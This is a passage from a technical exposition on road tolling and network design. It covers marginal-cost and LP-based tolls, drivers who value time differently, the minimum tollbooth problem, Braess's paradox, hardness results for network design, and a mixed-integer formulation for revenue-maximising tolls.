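A planner who can put any toll on any road, and who wants the least total travel time, can first compute the system optimum, as though drivers followed instructions, and then look for tolls that make this traffic pattern an equilibrium. This avoids computing a new equilibrium for every candidate plan. The first step is an ordinary optimisation, which, as Boyles and colleagues point out, differs from the equilibrium problem only in its objective. The second step uses a formula if all drivers value time alike, and a linear program if they do not.

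### Marginal-cost tolls

Let $y$ be the system optimum. Applied to total travel time instead of the Beckmann potential, the earlier Lagrange argument gives, for every route $r$ of pair $w$,

$$\sum_{e \in r} \big(t_e(y_e) + y_e t_e'(y_e)\big) = \mu_w \ \text{ if } h_r > 0, \qquad \ge \mu_w \ \text{ if } h_r = 0 .$$

The same pattern $y$ is an equilibrium under tolls $\tau$ when

$$\sum_{e \in r} \big(t_e(y_e) + \tau_e\big) = \lambda_w \ \text{ if } h_r > 0, \qquad \ge \lambda_w \ \text{ if } h_r = 0 .$$

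The two conditions coincide if every road has the toll

$$\tau_e = y_e\, t_e'(y_e),$$

which is the delay that one more driver imposes on the others, and hence the name marginal-cost toll. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, trace the idea back to 1920. The result needs differentiable delay functions and drivers who all trade time against money at the same rate.

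The argument does not need total travel time to be convex, since any optimum satisfies the first condition. But Cole and colleagues note that finding the optimum is NP-hard without convexity. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for a whole class of problems that researchers believe have none.

In the two-road example the optimum is $y_1 = \tfrac34$, $y_2 = \tfrac14$, and both delay functions have slope 1, so the tolls are $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac14$. Travel time plus toll is then $0.75 + 0.75$ on road 1 and $1.25 + 0.25$ on road 2, or 1.5 hours on each. Since demand is fixed, only the difference between the tolls, $\tfrac12$, affects route choice. The two tolls therefore produce the same flows as the half-hour toll on road 1 alone, but they collect 0.625 hours instead of 0.375.

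When people can choose not to travel, the level of the tolls matters as well as the difference between them. In the variable-demand version of the example, the marginal-cost tolls are $\tfrac12$ on road 1 and zero on road 2, which is empty. Raising both tolls by a quarter of an hour keeps the difference the same but deters too many trips. Traffic on road 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.417, and welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.486.

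The formula gives a fixed toll for one demand forecast, whereas *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) studies whether tolls can stay optimal at every level of demand.

### Tolls for any target pattern

A planner may want some other traffic pattern, for instance one that keeps a route clear for ambulances. Marginal-cost tolls are no help there, but linear programming is. Harks (2019), in *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification*, sets out the method in general form. Let $y$ now be any target. Hold travel times at their target values and solve

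$$\min_x \ \sum_e t_e(y_e)\, x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \text{ feasible}, \quad x_e \le y_e \ \text{ for every road } e .$$

The times are constants, so the problem is linear. Each limit $x_e \le y_e$ has a dual price, the rate at which the total would fall if the limit were loosened slightly, and these prices are the tolls. By linear programming duality, the target is still an optimal solution when the planner drops the limits and charges the tolls instead. Without the limits, each driver's route can be chosen independently, so at an optimum every driver takes a route with the lowest sum of target times and tolls, which is Wardrop's condition.

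For the two-road optimum the fixed times are 0.75 and 1.25, and the dual problem is

$$\max\ \lambda - 0.75\,\tau_1 - 0.25\,\tau_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda \le 0.75 + \tau_1, \quad \lambda \le 1.25 + \tau_2, \quad \tau \ge 0 .$$

Its maximum is 0.875, the optimal total travel time, and every pair of nonnegative tolls with $\tau_1 - \tau_2 = \tfrac12$ reaches it.

A city network has too many routes to list in this way, so the usual formulation gives each junction a label. Let $\phi^w_v$ stand for the cost of getting from the origin of pair $w$ to junction $v$, with $\phi^w = 0$ at the origin. Tolls $\tau \ge 0$ enforce the target $y$ exactly when there are labels with

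$$\phi^w_v - \phi^w_u \le t_e(y_e) + \tau_e \quad \text{for every pair } w \text{ and every road } e \text{ from } u \text{ to } v,$$

$$\sum_w d_w\, \phi^w_{\text{destination}} = \sum_e y_e \big(t_e(y_e) + \tau_e\big).$$

The inequalities keep each label from exceeding the cost of the cheapest route. The equation requires the drivers' total cost to equal what it would be if they all took cheapest routes. These constraints are linear in the labels and tolls together, and there is only one inequality per road and pair. The planner can therefore choose among all the tolls that work by solving a linear program that minimizes, for example, revenue or the highest toll. In the example, minimizing revenue gives tolls of $\tfrac12$ and 0.

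### Which patterns tolls can enforce

Harks calls a traffic pattern minimal if it minimises some sum of strictly increasing functions of road traffic. Equivalently, no other feasible pattern has less traffic on some road and no more on any. Every minimal pattern is enforceable, and if every road takes some time and tolls are not negative, no other pattern is. This is because, for any pattern that is not minimal, another feasible pattern uses some roads less and none more. At the same times and tolls, the total cost of that other pattern is lower, so some drivers in the original pattern are not on their cheapest routes.

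Suppose that drivers from A to B all go through C, while drivers from A to C all go through B. The first group keeps its route only if the roads from A to C and C to B together cost no more than the direct road to B. The second group keeps its route only if the roads from A to B and B to C together cost no more than the direct road to C. Adding the two conditions shows that the total cost of the two roads between B and C would have to be zero or less, so no tolls can sustain this pattern. A planner wouldn't want it either, since the two groups could swap routes and empty both roads between B and C. When delays are positive, the system optimum is always minimal.

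As in the untolled case, if delays strictly increase with traffic, the equilibrium traffic on each road is unique, at least when there are finitely many types of driver. The target is then the only possible outcome.

Similar results now exist for traffic that varies over the day. *Are System Optimal Dynamic Flows Implementable by Tolls?* (2025) proves that tolls can enforce a system optimum when all drivers share a destination. Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026), in *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, extend this to drivers with different preferences. They show that with one destination and positive travel times, time-varying tolls can enforce any flow pattern in which no traffic leaves the destination after reaching it, provided the underlying optimisation problem satisfies a duality condition. For several destinations, they characterise the enforceable patterns by duality but give no such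 simple rule.

### Drivers who value time differently

A £4 toll deters a student more than a surgeon. Marginal-cost tolls could account for this only if the two drivers paid different amounts on the same road, and the toll collector would then have to tell them apart. The question is whether a single toll per road can still produce the system optimum.

For one origin-destination pair, Cole and colleagues proved that tolls can produce the target traffic on every road, for any distribution of values of time, provided every driver cares at least a little about money. Their proof imagines a planner who keeps adjusting the tolls between zero and a large ceiling, raising them on roads with more than the target traffic and lowering them on roads with less. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of tolls unchanged. The hard part is to show that these tolls meet the target,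 since the rule would also stop changing them if some roads were at the ceiling and still too full while others were free and too empty. With a high enough ceiling this cannot happen, because drivers would leave the expensive roads.

A proof of this kind does not show how to compute the tolls. If there are finitely many types of driver and the delay functions are convex, Cole and colleagues compute them by solving linear inequalities like those above, with one set of labels for each type. This requires knowing how much of each type is on each road at the optimum, and only the fixed-point theorem guarantees that the inequalities have a solution.

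Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004), in *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games*, removed both limitations and allowed any number of origin-destination pairs. If type $i$ values an hour at $v_i$ pounds, their approach amounts to solving

$$\min\ \sum_i v_i \sum_e t_e(y_e)\, x^i_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x^i_e \le y_e \ \text{ for every road } e,$$

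with each type's traffic feasible. The dual prices are again the tolls, now in pounds, and the solution itself shows which drivers take which road. The program has polynomial size when the number of types does. Every minimal pattern is enforceable in this setting too, including those that minimise the longest trip or a weighted average of delays. Independently, Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (2004), in *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, extended the result for the system optimum to many pairs, also by duality.

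Suppose that 40 per cent of drivers in the two-road example value an hour at £8 and the rest at £20. The quarter of traffic that belongs on road 2 should come from the first group, for whom the extra half hour costs £4 each, so the right toll on road 1 is £4. A planner who used the average value of time, £15.20, would charge £7.60. The whole first group would then move to road 2, and total travel time would be 0.92, compared with 0.875 at the right toll and 1 with no toll.

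In the results above, drivers may differ in how much they mind delay, but each adds equally to congestion. *Optimal Tolling for Multitype Mixed Autonomous Traffic Networks* (2020) examines human-driven and automated vehicles that take up different amounts of road. In this setting, even the best tolls that charge every vehicle on a road the same amount can lead to an equilibrium arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

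The tolls can also be large. Fleischer and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows exponentially with the size of the network but does not depend on the number of drivers. They also show that tolls of that order may be necessary in a more general class of congestion games.

Even moderate tolls can cancel out everything drivers gain from shorter travel times. Suppose one road always takes an hour and the other takes $x^4$ hours when it carries $x$ of one unit of traffic. Without tolls, everyone takes the second road, which then takes an hour. At the system optimum, about 67 per cent of drivers take it, their trip lasts 0.2 hours, and the average travel time across both roads falls to 0.465 hours. But this requires a toll equivalent to 0.8 hours, so every driver still bears a cost of exactly one hour unless the planner returns the money. As the power increases, the optimal travel time approaches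 zero, while each driver's cost stays at an hour. Cole and colleagues proved that the total cost to drivers stays within a constant factor of the optimal travel time on every network only if drivers' sensitivity to tolls has no upper limit, which rules out any finite list of driver types.

### Few toll booths

Marginal-cost tolls require a booth on nearly every busy road. Many other sets of tolls produce the same traffic pattern, so a planner will naturally want the one with the fewest booths. Donald Hearn and Motakuri Ramana posed this as the minimum tollbooth problem in the 1990s. The conditions on the tolls are still linear, but the number of nonzero tolls is not a linear function, which makes the problem much harder.

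*New Complexity Results and Algorithms for the Minimum Tollbooth Problem* (Basu, Lianeas and Nikolova, 2015) proved that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of 1.1377 of the fewest booths, even with one origin-destination pair and linear delays. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which takes a set of points joined by lines and asks for the fewest points such that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. For each point $i$, the proof builds a small road network with junctions $a_i, b_i, c_i, d_i$. Travel times at the system optimum are as follows.

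| Road | Hours | In use at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| start to $a_i$, and $d_i$ to end | 0 | yes |
| $a_i$ to $b_i$, and $c_i$ to $d_i$ | 1 | yes |
| $b_i$ to $c_i$ | 0 | yes |
| $a_i$ to $d_i$ directly | 3 | yes |
| start to $b_i$, and $c_i$ to end | 1.5 | no |
| $b_i$ to $c_j$, and $b_j$ to $c_i$, if a line joins $i$ and $j$ | 0.5 | no |

The route through $b_i$ and $c_i$ takes two hours and the direct road takes three. Both are in use, so time plus toll must be equal on both, which requires at least one booth in each piece. One booth is enough only if it is on the middle road from $b_i$ to $c_i$ and charges a toll equivalent to one hour. The same toll on the road from $a_i$ to $b_i$ would send drivers to the 1.5-hour road from the start to $b_i$.

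Suppose a line joins points $i$ and $j$, and both pieces have a single booth on the middle road. A driver can avoid both booths by going from $a_i$ to $b_i$, crossing to $c_j$ and finishing at $d_j$, which takes 2.5 hours. Preventing this takes only one extra booth if one of the two pieces has two booths, charging half an hour each on the roads from $a$ to $b$ and from $c$ to $d$. Booths on the two crossing roads would also work but would take two extra. The points whose pieces have two booths therefore form a vertex cover. With $n$ points, the minimum number of booths is $n$ plus the size of the smallest cover.

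It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs whose smallest cover has about 62 per cent of the points from graphs whose smallest cover has at least 84 per cent. These covers correspond to $1.62n$ and $1.84n$ booths, and the ratio of the two gives the factor of 1.1377. The marginal-cost tolls on this network are easy to find. They are half an hour on the two outer roads of every piece, which requires $2n$ booths.

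This proof relies heavily on unused roads, which a planner might simply close. Basu and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard when every road is in use, but they leave open whether a fast algorithm could come arbitrarily close to the minimum in that case. In *The Minimum Tollbooth Problem in Atomic Network Congestion Games with Unsplittable Flows*, Nickerl (2019) models traffic as individual vehicles instead of a continuous flow and gives evidence that the problem stays hard even when only a few booths are needed.

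The good news concerns series-parallel networks, those that can be built up from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. For these Basu and colleagues give an exact algorithm whose running time grows at most with the cube of the number of roads:

1. For a set of parallel roads, sort them by travel time at the optimum. To raise the cost of crossing to $L$, toll every road that takes less than $L$. This gives a list of the highest cost that each number of booths can produce.
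2. Combine the lists of two joined networks. End to end, their costs add. Side by side, the lower cost counts. For each total number of booths, keep the best division between the two parts.
3. For the whole network, read off the fewest booths that raise the cost to the time of the longest route in use, and work back down to place them.

Suppose three parallel two-minute roads lead to a three-minute bridge, and a ten-minute bypass avoids both the roads and the bridge. The algorithm puts one booth on the bridge, charging the equivalent of five minutes, instead of one on each of the three roads. The algorithm relies on the fact that in series-parallel networks, a higher travel cost never requires fewer booths. This isn't true of all networks, and Basu and colleagues give a small one where a cost of 3 requires three booths and a cost of 4 requires only two.

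Surprisingly, finding the smallest set of booths that can enforce every pattern is easier than finding the smallest set for one pattern. Klimm and Matuschke (2026), in *When to Identify Is to Control*, solve the every-pattern problem for one origin-destination pair, with negative tolls (subsidies) allowed. The roads without booths must contain no loop, ignoring the direction of travel. This suffices because one can label junctions by travel time along the booth-free roads, then set each toll so that the road's cost equals the difference between the labels at its ends. Every route then costs the same, so any pattern is an equilibrium. The condition requires many booths, since in a ten-by-ten grid of junctions joined by two-way streets, at most 99 of the 360 one-way roads can go without one.

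### Checking whether the two-step method applies

A planner with a real network should ask whether every road that needs a toll can have one, whether any toll caps are high enough, and whether the aim is really to minimize total travel time. The planner can use the linear conditions to answer the first two questions together. With the system optimum as the target, the planner sets $\tau_e = 0$ on every road that may not be tolled, adds the caps, and uses a solver to check whether the conditions have a solution. If they do, permitted tolls can produce the optimum. If they don't, the planner faces a second-best problem, which is much harder.

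In the two-road example, the toll on road 1 has to be 0.5 hours higher than the toll on road 2. A ban on tolling road 2 does no harm, because a toll of 0.5 hours on road 1 is enough, but a ban on tolling road 1 does harm, because road 2 would need a subsidy of 0.5 hours. A cap of 0.4 hours on both tolls also does harm, because it is less than the required difference.

If the planner has an objective, such as total emissions, that depends only on the traffic on each road, the planner can choose the traffic pattern first and the tolls afterwards, provided the best pattern is minimal and the planner can compute it. This does not work for an objective that includes the tolls themselves, such as revenue, because the value of a pattern then depends on which tolls support it.

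## Why restricted tolls and building decisions are hard to optimise

When a planner can toll only some roads, or has to decide which roads to build, the two-step method of the previous section generally fails, and the planner has to evaluate each plan by the equilibrium it leads to. Total travel time is then hard to minimise because, as a function of the plan, it has corners and sometimes several local minima. It can also rise when the planner adds a road.

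### Corners in the drivers' response

Masiha and colleagues give a very small example. One unit of traffic chooses between a road that takes $x_1$ hours and a road with a fixed cost of $\theta$ hours, which the planner sets. If $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, the two roads cost the same when $x_1 = \theta$. At a higher $\theta$ everyone takes the first road, and at a negative $\theta$ (a subsidy) nobody does. Hence

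$$x_1(\theta) = \min\{1, \max\{0, \theta\}\},$$

which is the toll itself, clipped to between 0 and 1. This response never jumps, but it has no derivative at 0 or at 1, where one of the roads goes out of use. The planner's objective inherits such kinks. If the second road takes no time and $\theta$ is purely a toll, total travel time is $\theta^2$ up to a toll of one hour and stays at 1 beyond it, so its slope drops from 2 to 0. The two-road example has a kink of the same kind at a toll of two hours, where road 1 empties.

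Masiha and colleagues describe a family of examples in which the number of kinks grows in proportion to the number of routes. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* studies a single price per unit of emissions, which raises the cost of every road in proportion to what cars emit on it. With piecewise affine delays, the traffic pattern is also piecewise affine in the price, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the input. Yet binary search finds, in polynomial time, the lowest price that keeps emissions within a given limit, because total emissions never rise as the price increases.

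Kinks make optimisation harder when the objective changes from rising to falling at one of them. Hoefer, Olbrich and Skopalik construct such a case in *Taxing Subnetworks*, using three parallel roads. Road 1 takes $1 + x$ hours, roads 2 and 3 each take $x$ hours, and the planner may toll only road 3. Demand is $1 + \sqrt3/2$ (about 1.866).

| Toll on road 3 | Traffic on road 1 | Traffic on road 2 | Traffic on road 3 | Total travel time |
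|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 1.741 |
| 0.134 | 0 | 1 | 0.866 | 1.750 |
| 0.25 | 0.039 | 1.039 | 0.789 | 1.741 |
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 1.122 | 0.622 | 1.783 |

A small toll only unbalances the traffic on two identical roads, so total time rises. At a toll of 0.134 hours, road 2 takes an hour and drivers begin to use road 1. Road 1 was empty, so the drivers who switch to it delay almost nobody, and total time falls until the toll reaches 0.25 hours. Tolls of 0 and 0.25 hours are equally good at this level of traffic. The best toll is zero with slightly less traffic and 0.25 hours with slightly more, so a small error in the demand forecast can change the best toll by 0.25 hours.

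A planner who raised the toll from zero in small steps and stopped when total travel time began to rise would never reach the second low point. With demand just under 2, stopping there leaves total travel time about 2 per cent above the best achievable.

### A route is in use or it is dearer

Wardrop's condition for a single route $r$ of pair $w$ is

$$h_r \ge 0, \qquad c_r - \lambda_w \ge 0, \qquad h_r\,(c_r - \lambda_w) = 0 .$$

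At a Wardrop equilibrium, each route either has no traffic or costs no more than the cheapest route. Optimisers call this a complementarity condition. When tolls are fixed, minimising the Beckmann potential gives traffic flows that satisfy it. If the planner also chooses the tolls, the set of feasible plans is no longer convex, so the average of two feasible plans may not be feasible.

The two-road example shows this. Everyone uses road 1 when it has no toll, and nobody does when the toll is three hours. Averaging these two plans gives a toll of 1.5 hours with half the traffic on each road. Road 1 would then cost 2 hours and road 2 only 1.5, so drivers would leave road 1, and the averaged plan is not an equilibrium. Solvers for convex problems rely on the average of two feasible plans also being feasible.

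The condition also causes difficulties for general nonlinear solvers. These usually use Lagrange multipliers to test whether a plan is optimal, and the theory behind that test requires the constraints to satisfy a constraint qualification. The common Mangasarian-Fromovitz version requires the gradients of the equations to be linearly independent. It also requires a small move that, to first order, preserves every equation and makes every binding inequality strict. Write $a$ for a route's traffic and $b$ for its excess cost, so that $a \ge 0$, $b \ge 0$ and $ab = 0$. If $a = 0$ and $b > 0$, any move that preserves $ab = 0$ to first order keeps $a$ at zero, so $a \ge 0$ cannot become strict. The same is true of $b$ if $a > 0$ and $b = 0$. If both are zero, the gradient of $ab$ is zero, so the gradients are not linearly independent. One of these cases applies to every route in every equilibrium,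 so the qualification fails at every feasible plan. Multipliers may then be unbounded or may not exist, and a standard solver can stall or stop at a poor plan.

Most of the difficulty arises because the planner doesn't know in advance which routes drivers will use. If the used routes were known and delays were affine, Wardrop's condition would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, and the planner could minimise total travel time, a convex function, subject to these constraints. But 20 routes between one origin and one destination allow more than a million possible sets of used routes.

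### Braess's paradox

Building decisions are also hard to optimise because a new road can slow everyone down, as Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968. In the version in *Selfish Routing* (Roughgarden, 2002), one unit of traffic travels from a suburb to a station through either junction V or junction W. The road from the suburb to V takes $x$ hours when it carries $x$ units of traffic, and the road from V to the station always takes one hour. On the route through W, the first road always takes one hour and the second takes $x$ hours. Half the drivers take each route, so each trip takes $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ hours.

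Now the planner adds a road from V to W that takes no time. The road from the suburb to V never takes more than an hour, so going to W through V is never slower than going there directly. Likewise, going from V to the station through W is never slower than going there directly. Everyone ends up on the route through V and then W, which takes $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$ hours. The old routes now take two hours as well, so nobody gains by switching back.

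Closing the new road would undo the damage, and so would a toll on it equivalent to half an hour, because no driver would then use the road. Either change would cut each driver's cost from 2 hours to 1.5, whereas a toll in the two-road example raises each driver's cost.

Whether the new road does harm depends on how much traffic there is:

| Total traffic | Trip without the new road | Trip with it |
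|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The road helps when demand is below two thirds, does harm between two thirds and 2, and is unused when demand is 2 or more. A planner therefore needs a demand forecast to judge it.

Milchtaich (2006) showed that, with a single origin and destination, Braess's paradox can occur only on networks that are not series-parallel, so it cannot occur on parallel roads or on sets of parallel roads joined end to end. Cities have reported faster traffic after closing roads, as Seoul did when it removed the Cheonggye Expressway. These reports are weaker evidence of the paradox than the arithmetic above, because some people also give up driving when a road closes.

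Because of Braess's paradox, building more roads may be worse than building fewer, even if construction is free. An algorithm therefore cannot use the equilibrium with every road built to judge what the best selection could achieve.

### Deciding which roads to keep

Hardness proofs show that a better method would not remove these difficulties, provided NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, as researchers generally believe.

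In Roughgarden's version of discrete network design, the planner closes roads in an existing network to reduce travel time at equilibrium. With affine delays, closing no roads gives a travel time at most 4/3 times that of the best plan. This follows from the price-of-anarchy bound, because closing roads cannot improve the system optimum. Roughgarden proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. In effect, no fast test can reliably distinguish networks where Braess's paradox is severe from those where it does not occur.

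With general delay functions, the corresponding limit for one origin-destination pair is $n/2$, rounded down, where $n$ is the number of junctions. The lazy plan achieves this limit, and no fast algorithm can guarantee better. Braess's network has four junctions, so its limit is 2. It reaches that limit if the two congestible roads take no time up to half a unit of traffic and $2x - 1$ hours above that. The trip then takes one hour without the link and two hours with it, because everyone again drives through V and W. For polynomial delays of degree $p$, the limit grows roughly as $p/\log p$, so fast algorithms can guarantee less as delays get steeper.

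### Deciding how much capacity to build

In the continuous problem that Gairing and colleagues study, every road starts with no capacity and is infinitely slow until the planner buys some. The planner wants to minimise the sum of travel time and building cost. Gairing and colleagues proved that this problem is strongly NP-complete and APX-hard, even when all delays are affine. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in the input are small. APX-hard means that there is some constant factor above 1 that no fast algorithm can guarantee. Fast algorithms can guarantee larger constant factors for this problem, but not for road closures with general delays.

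The hardness proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a road network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_5$ is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has two kinds of traffic:

- For each variable, one unit of traffic chooses between a "true" route and a "false" route. Each route has one road for every clause. Such a road takes $x/z$ hours with traffic $x$ and capacity $z$, and each unit of capacity costs 1. The cheapest way to carry one unit of traffic is to buy one unit of capacity, at a combined cost of 2 per road.
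- For each clause, one unit of traffic chooses between a private road and a route over three of the variables' roads, one for each part of the clause. The private road takes a little over four hours and its capacity is almost free.

The planner wants the clause traffic on the private roads, where each unit has a total cost of slightly more than 4, compared with at least 6 on the variables' roads. But if all three variables' roads on the clause drivers' route have one unit of capacity and carry one unit of traffic, that trip takes three hours, and the drivers prefer it to the four-hour trip by private road. The only way to stop them without adding to the total cost is to leave at least one of the three roads unbuilt.

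If the puzzle has a solution, the planner can build, for each variable, the route opposite to its value in the solution, which leaves the roads that match the solution unbuilt. The solution makes at least one part of every clause true, so every clause's three-road route has a gap. The total cost is then as low as if the drivers obeyed orders.

If the puzzle has no solution, then for at least one clause all three roads carry half a unit or more of the variables' traffic. To keep the clause's drivers off those roads, the planner has to slow them by buying too little capacity, which adds at least 1/8 to the total cost. Letting the clause's drivers use the roads adds even more. An algorithm that found the cheapest network would therefore solve the puzzle.

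This construction needs many destinations. Gairing and colleagues show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when all drivers share one destination. The planner finds the cheapest route from each origin and buys capacity only on a tree of such routes leading to the destination. Each driver then has only one route, so the equilibrium must match the plan.

That argument fails if the planner starts with an existing network. Bhaskar, Ligett and Schulman (2013), in *The Network Improvement Problem for Equilibrium Routing*, studied how to spend a budget on widening existing roads. Gairing and colleagues report that this problem is NP-complete even with one origin-destination pair and a simple chain of parallel roads. They also studied planners who minimise travel time alone, with a spending limit on each road, and found that for affine delays no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation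 factor below 4/3. They left open whether the same holds with only an overall budget.

### Setting tolls on some of the roads

Hoefer and colleagues proved that finding the best tolls on a given subset of roads is NP-hard with two origin-destination pairs and linear delays. They start from the partition problem, which asks whether one can split a list of whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ into two groups with equal sums. Their network is a chain of $n$ small parts, each with one toll road. Like the three-road example, each part has two separate best tolls, in this case 0 and $a_i$. A second group of drivers responds to the sum of all the tolls, and its total travel time is least when that sum is exactly half of $a_1 + \dots + a_n$. The planner can satisfy both groups only if the numbers split evenly. (The second group's best total time is 7/8 of the square of its demand, which is the 0.875 of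 the two-road example on a larger scale.)

On parallel roads with affine delays the problem is easy. Hoefer and colleagues give an algorithm that first divides the traffic between the untolled and the tolled roads. The untolled traffic settles into an equilibrium with a common travel time $L$. The planner can then achieve the best arrangement of the tolled traffic in which no road takes longer than $L$, by setting the toll on each road to $L$ minus its travel time. Within each group, roads come into use in order of their empty travel times, so with $n$ roads there are at most $n^2/4$ combinations of used roads to check. In a general network the number is exponential.

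*On the Efficiency of Restricted Tolls in Non-atomic Network Routing Games* (Bonifaci, Salek and Schäfer, 2010) extends the easy case to allow a separate toll cap on each road. Its algorithm solves several convex programs. It also covers the earlier problem, because a ban on tolling a road is a cap of zero.

Parallel roads occur in practice. In *Computing Network Tolls with Support Constraints*, Harks, Kleinert and colleagues (2015) give as examples the bridges and motorways that lead into a city centre, and the fast lane near Tel Aviv, where drivers pay a toll that varies with traffic. For parallel roads with more general delay functions, they compute tolls as close to the best as the planner wishes. The tolls are approximate because, even with quadratic delays, the best toll can be irrational.

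A planner who can toll every road without limit can reach the system optimum even if drivers value time differently. When tolls are capped, these differences make the problem harder. Jelinek, Klaas and Schäfer (2014) proved in *Computing Optimal Tolls with Arc Restrictions and Heterogeneous Players* that the problem with caps and such drivers is NP-complete, even with a single origin-destination pair and affine delays. It remains easy for such drivers on parallel roads with affine delays if the only restriction is which roads the planner may toll. Neither this proof nor the one for two origin-destination pairs covers identical drivers with a single origin and destination on a general network.

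The problem is harder still if the planner also chooses which roads to toll, up to a maximum number. Harks and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within any constant factor of the best one. The problem is also hard if tolls count as a cost to drivers. Hoefer and colleagues cite a proof by Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden that minimising travel time plus tolls is hard even when the planner may toll every road. A high enough toll effectively closes a road, so this problem includes finding roads that make traffic worse, as in Braess's paradox.

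### When even the equilibrium is hard to find

All these results assume that the planner can at least evaluate one given plan quickly, by minimising the Beckmann potential. That assumption fails when the delay functions differ by origin-destination pair, for instance because the traffic from a port consists of lorries, which lose more time on a crowded hill than cars do. A potential exists only if an extra lorry slows the cars as much as an extra car slows the lorries. (Differences in the value of time alone do not cause this problem, because they only change the fixed cost that a toll adds.)

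Klimm and Warode proved in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* that computing the equilibrium is then PPAD-hard, even with affine delays. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, typically because of a fixed-point theorem, but for which no fast algorithm is known. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game.

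*Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* relies on this result and adds a simpler proof for parallel roads. Two groups of drivers travel between the same two points, and each road stands for one move in a two-player game. The share of its traffic that a group sends over a road corresponds to the probability that a player chooses that move. If group 2 sends $y_l$ of its traffic over road $l$, group 1 needs $\sum_l A_{kl}\, y_l$ hours on road $k$, where $A_{kl}$ is player 1's cost when player 1 chooses move $k$ and player 2 chooses move $l$. Group 2's delays follow player 2's costs in the same way. Each group uses only its quickest roads exactly when each player uses only the lowest-cost moves, so every Wardrop equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game. The road network is odd, however, because the delay on one road depends on traffic on all the others. Klimm and Warode's proof needs a more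 complicated network, but each delay depends only on the traffic on its own road.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

An NP-hardness proof means that no fast algorithm solves every network unless P = NP, but it doesn't show how common the difficult networks are. The networks in the proofs are far from typical. In the 3-SAT network, for example, the planner has to withhold capacity from certain roads to keep certain drivers away.

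The proven gaps can also be too small to matter in practice. To prove APX-hardness, Gairing and colleagues start from a satisfiability problem in which it is hard to get within about one part in a thousand of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. When they translate this problem into a road network, the gap shrinks to less than a hundredth of one per cent of the total cost, which is smaller than the error in any planner's traffic forecast.

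Experiments on realistic networks are more encouraging than the theory. Harks and colleagues tested heuristics for choosing a limited number of toll roads, the problem for which they had ruled out any constant-factor approximation. On most of their large test networks, tolls on a few roads reduced total travel time significantly. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* reports that emissions on several real networks fall along a roughly convex curve as the price rises, so even low prices achieve a good part of the possible reduction. In the central Berlin network, the largest reduction was 4.2 per cent. These curves are based on approximate equilibria and use road length as a proxy for emissions.

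When tolls are set to minimise total travel time, the price of anarchy also limits how much a poor search can lose. If a city's untolled equilibrium has a total travel time 5 per cent above the system optimum, then charging no tolls is within 5 per cent of the best tolls. The limit does not apply when the planner wants revenue, because charging no tolls earns nothing, or when the planner is choosing what capacity to build, because the system optimum itself changes with what gets built.

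A heuristic that works well on test networks may still fail on another city's network. The planner can detect the failure only by comparing the plan with a proven bound on the best possible result.

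## Finding the best revenue tolls exactly

On a small network with affine delays, a solver can find the tolls that earn the most revenue and prove that no others earn more. To make this possible, the modeller replaces the condition "the traffic is an equilibrium" with ordinary equations and inequalities. A single optimisation problem remains, in which tolls and traffic are both unknown:

$$\max_{\tau,\,x}\ \sum_e \tau_e x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \tau_e \le \bar\tau_e, \quad x \in W(\tau).$$

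Here $\bar\tau_e$ is the cap on the toll for road $e$, which is zero on a toll-free road, and the delay on each road is $a_e + b_e x_e$. Several ways of rewriting $x \in W(\tau)$ describe the same equilibria, but a solver may need seconds with one and hours with another.

The difference arises because solvers use branch and bound, which starts by loosening the constraints that make the problem hard. The loosened problem is easy to solve, and its best value is an upper bound on the maximum revenue. If its solution breaks one of the original constraints, the solver splits the problem into parts, for instance tolls below one hour and tolls above it, and bounds each part separately. It discards a part once that part's bound is no higher than the revenue of a plan it has already found. The optimality gap is the difference between the highest remaining bound and the best plan's revenue, as a share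 of that revenue. If the bounds are loose, the solver has to examine many parts.

### A yes-or-no variable for each road and pair

Beck and colleagues start from Wardrop's condition. Let $x^w_e$ be the traffic of pair $w$ on road $e$, and let the label $\phi^w_v$ be the lowest cost of reaching junction $v$ from the pair's origin. For a road from $u$ to $v$, the excess cost

$$s^w_e = a_e + b_e x_e + \tau_e - (\phi^w_v - \phi^w_u)$$

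measures how much dearer it is to reach $v$ by this road than by the best way. At an equilibrium, either the pair has no traffic on the road or the excess cost is zero. A variable $z^w_e$, which must be 0 or 1, and a large constant $M$ express this choice:

$$0 \le x^w_e \le d_w\, z^w_e, \qquad 0 \le s^w_e \le M\,(1 - z^w_e).$$

If $z^w_e = 1$, the road may carry the pair's traffic and its excess cost must be zero. If $z^w_e = 0$, the road carries none of that traffic and its excess cost can be anything up to $M$.

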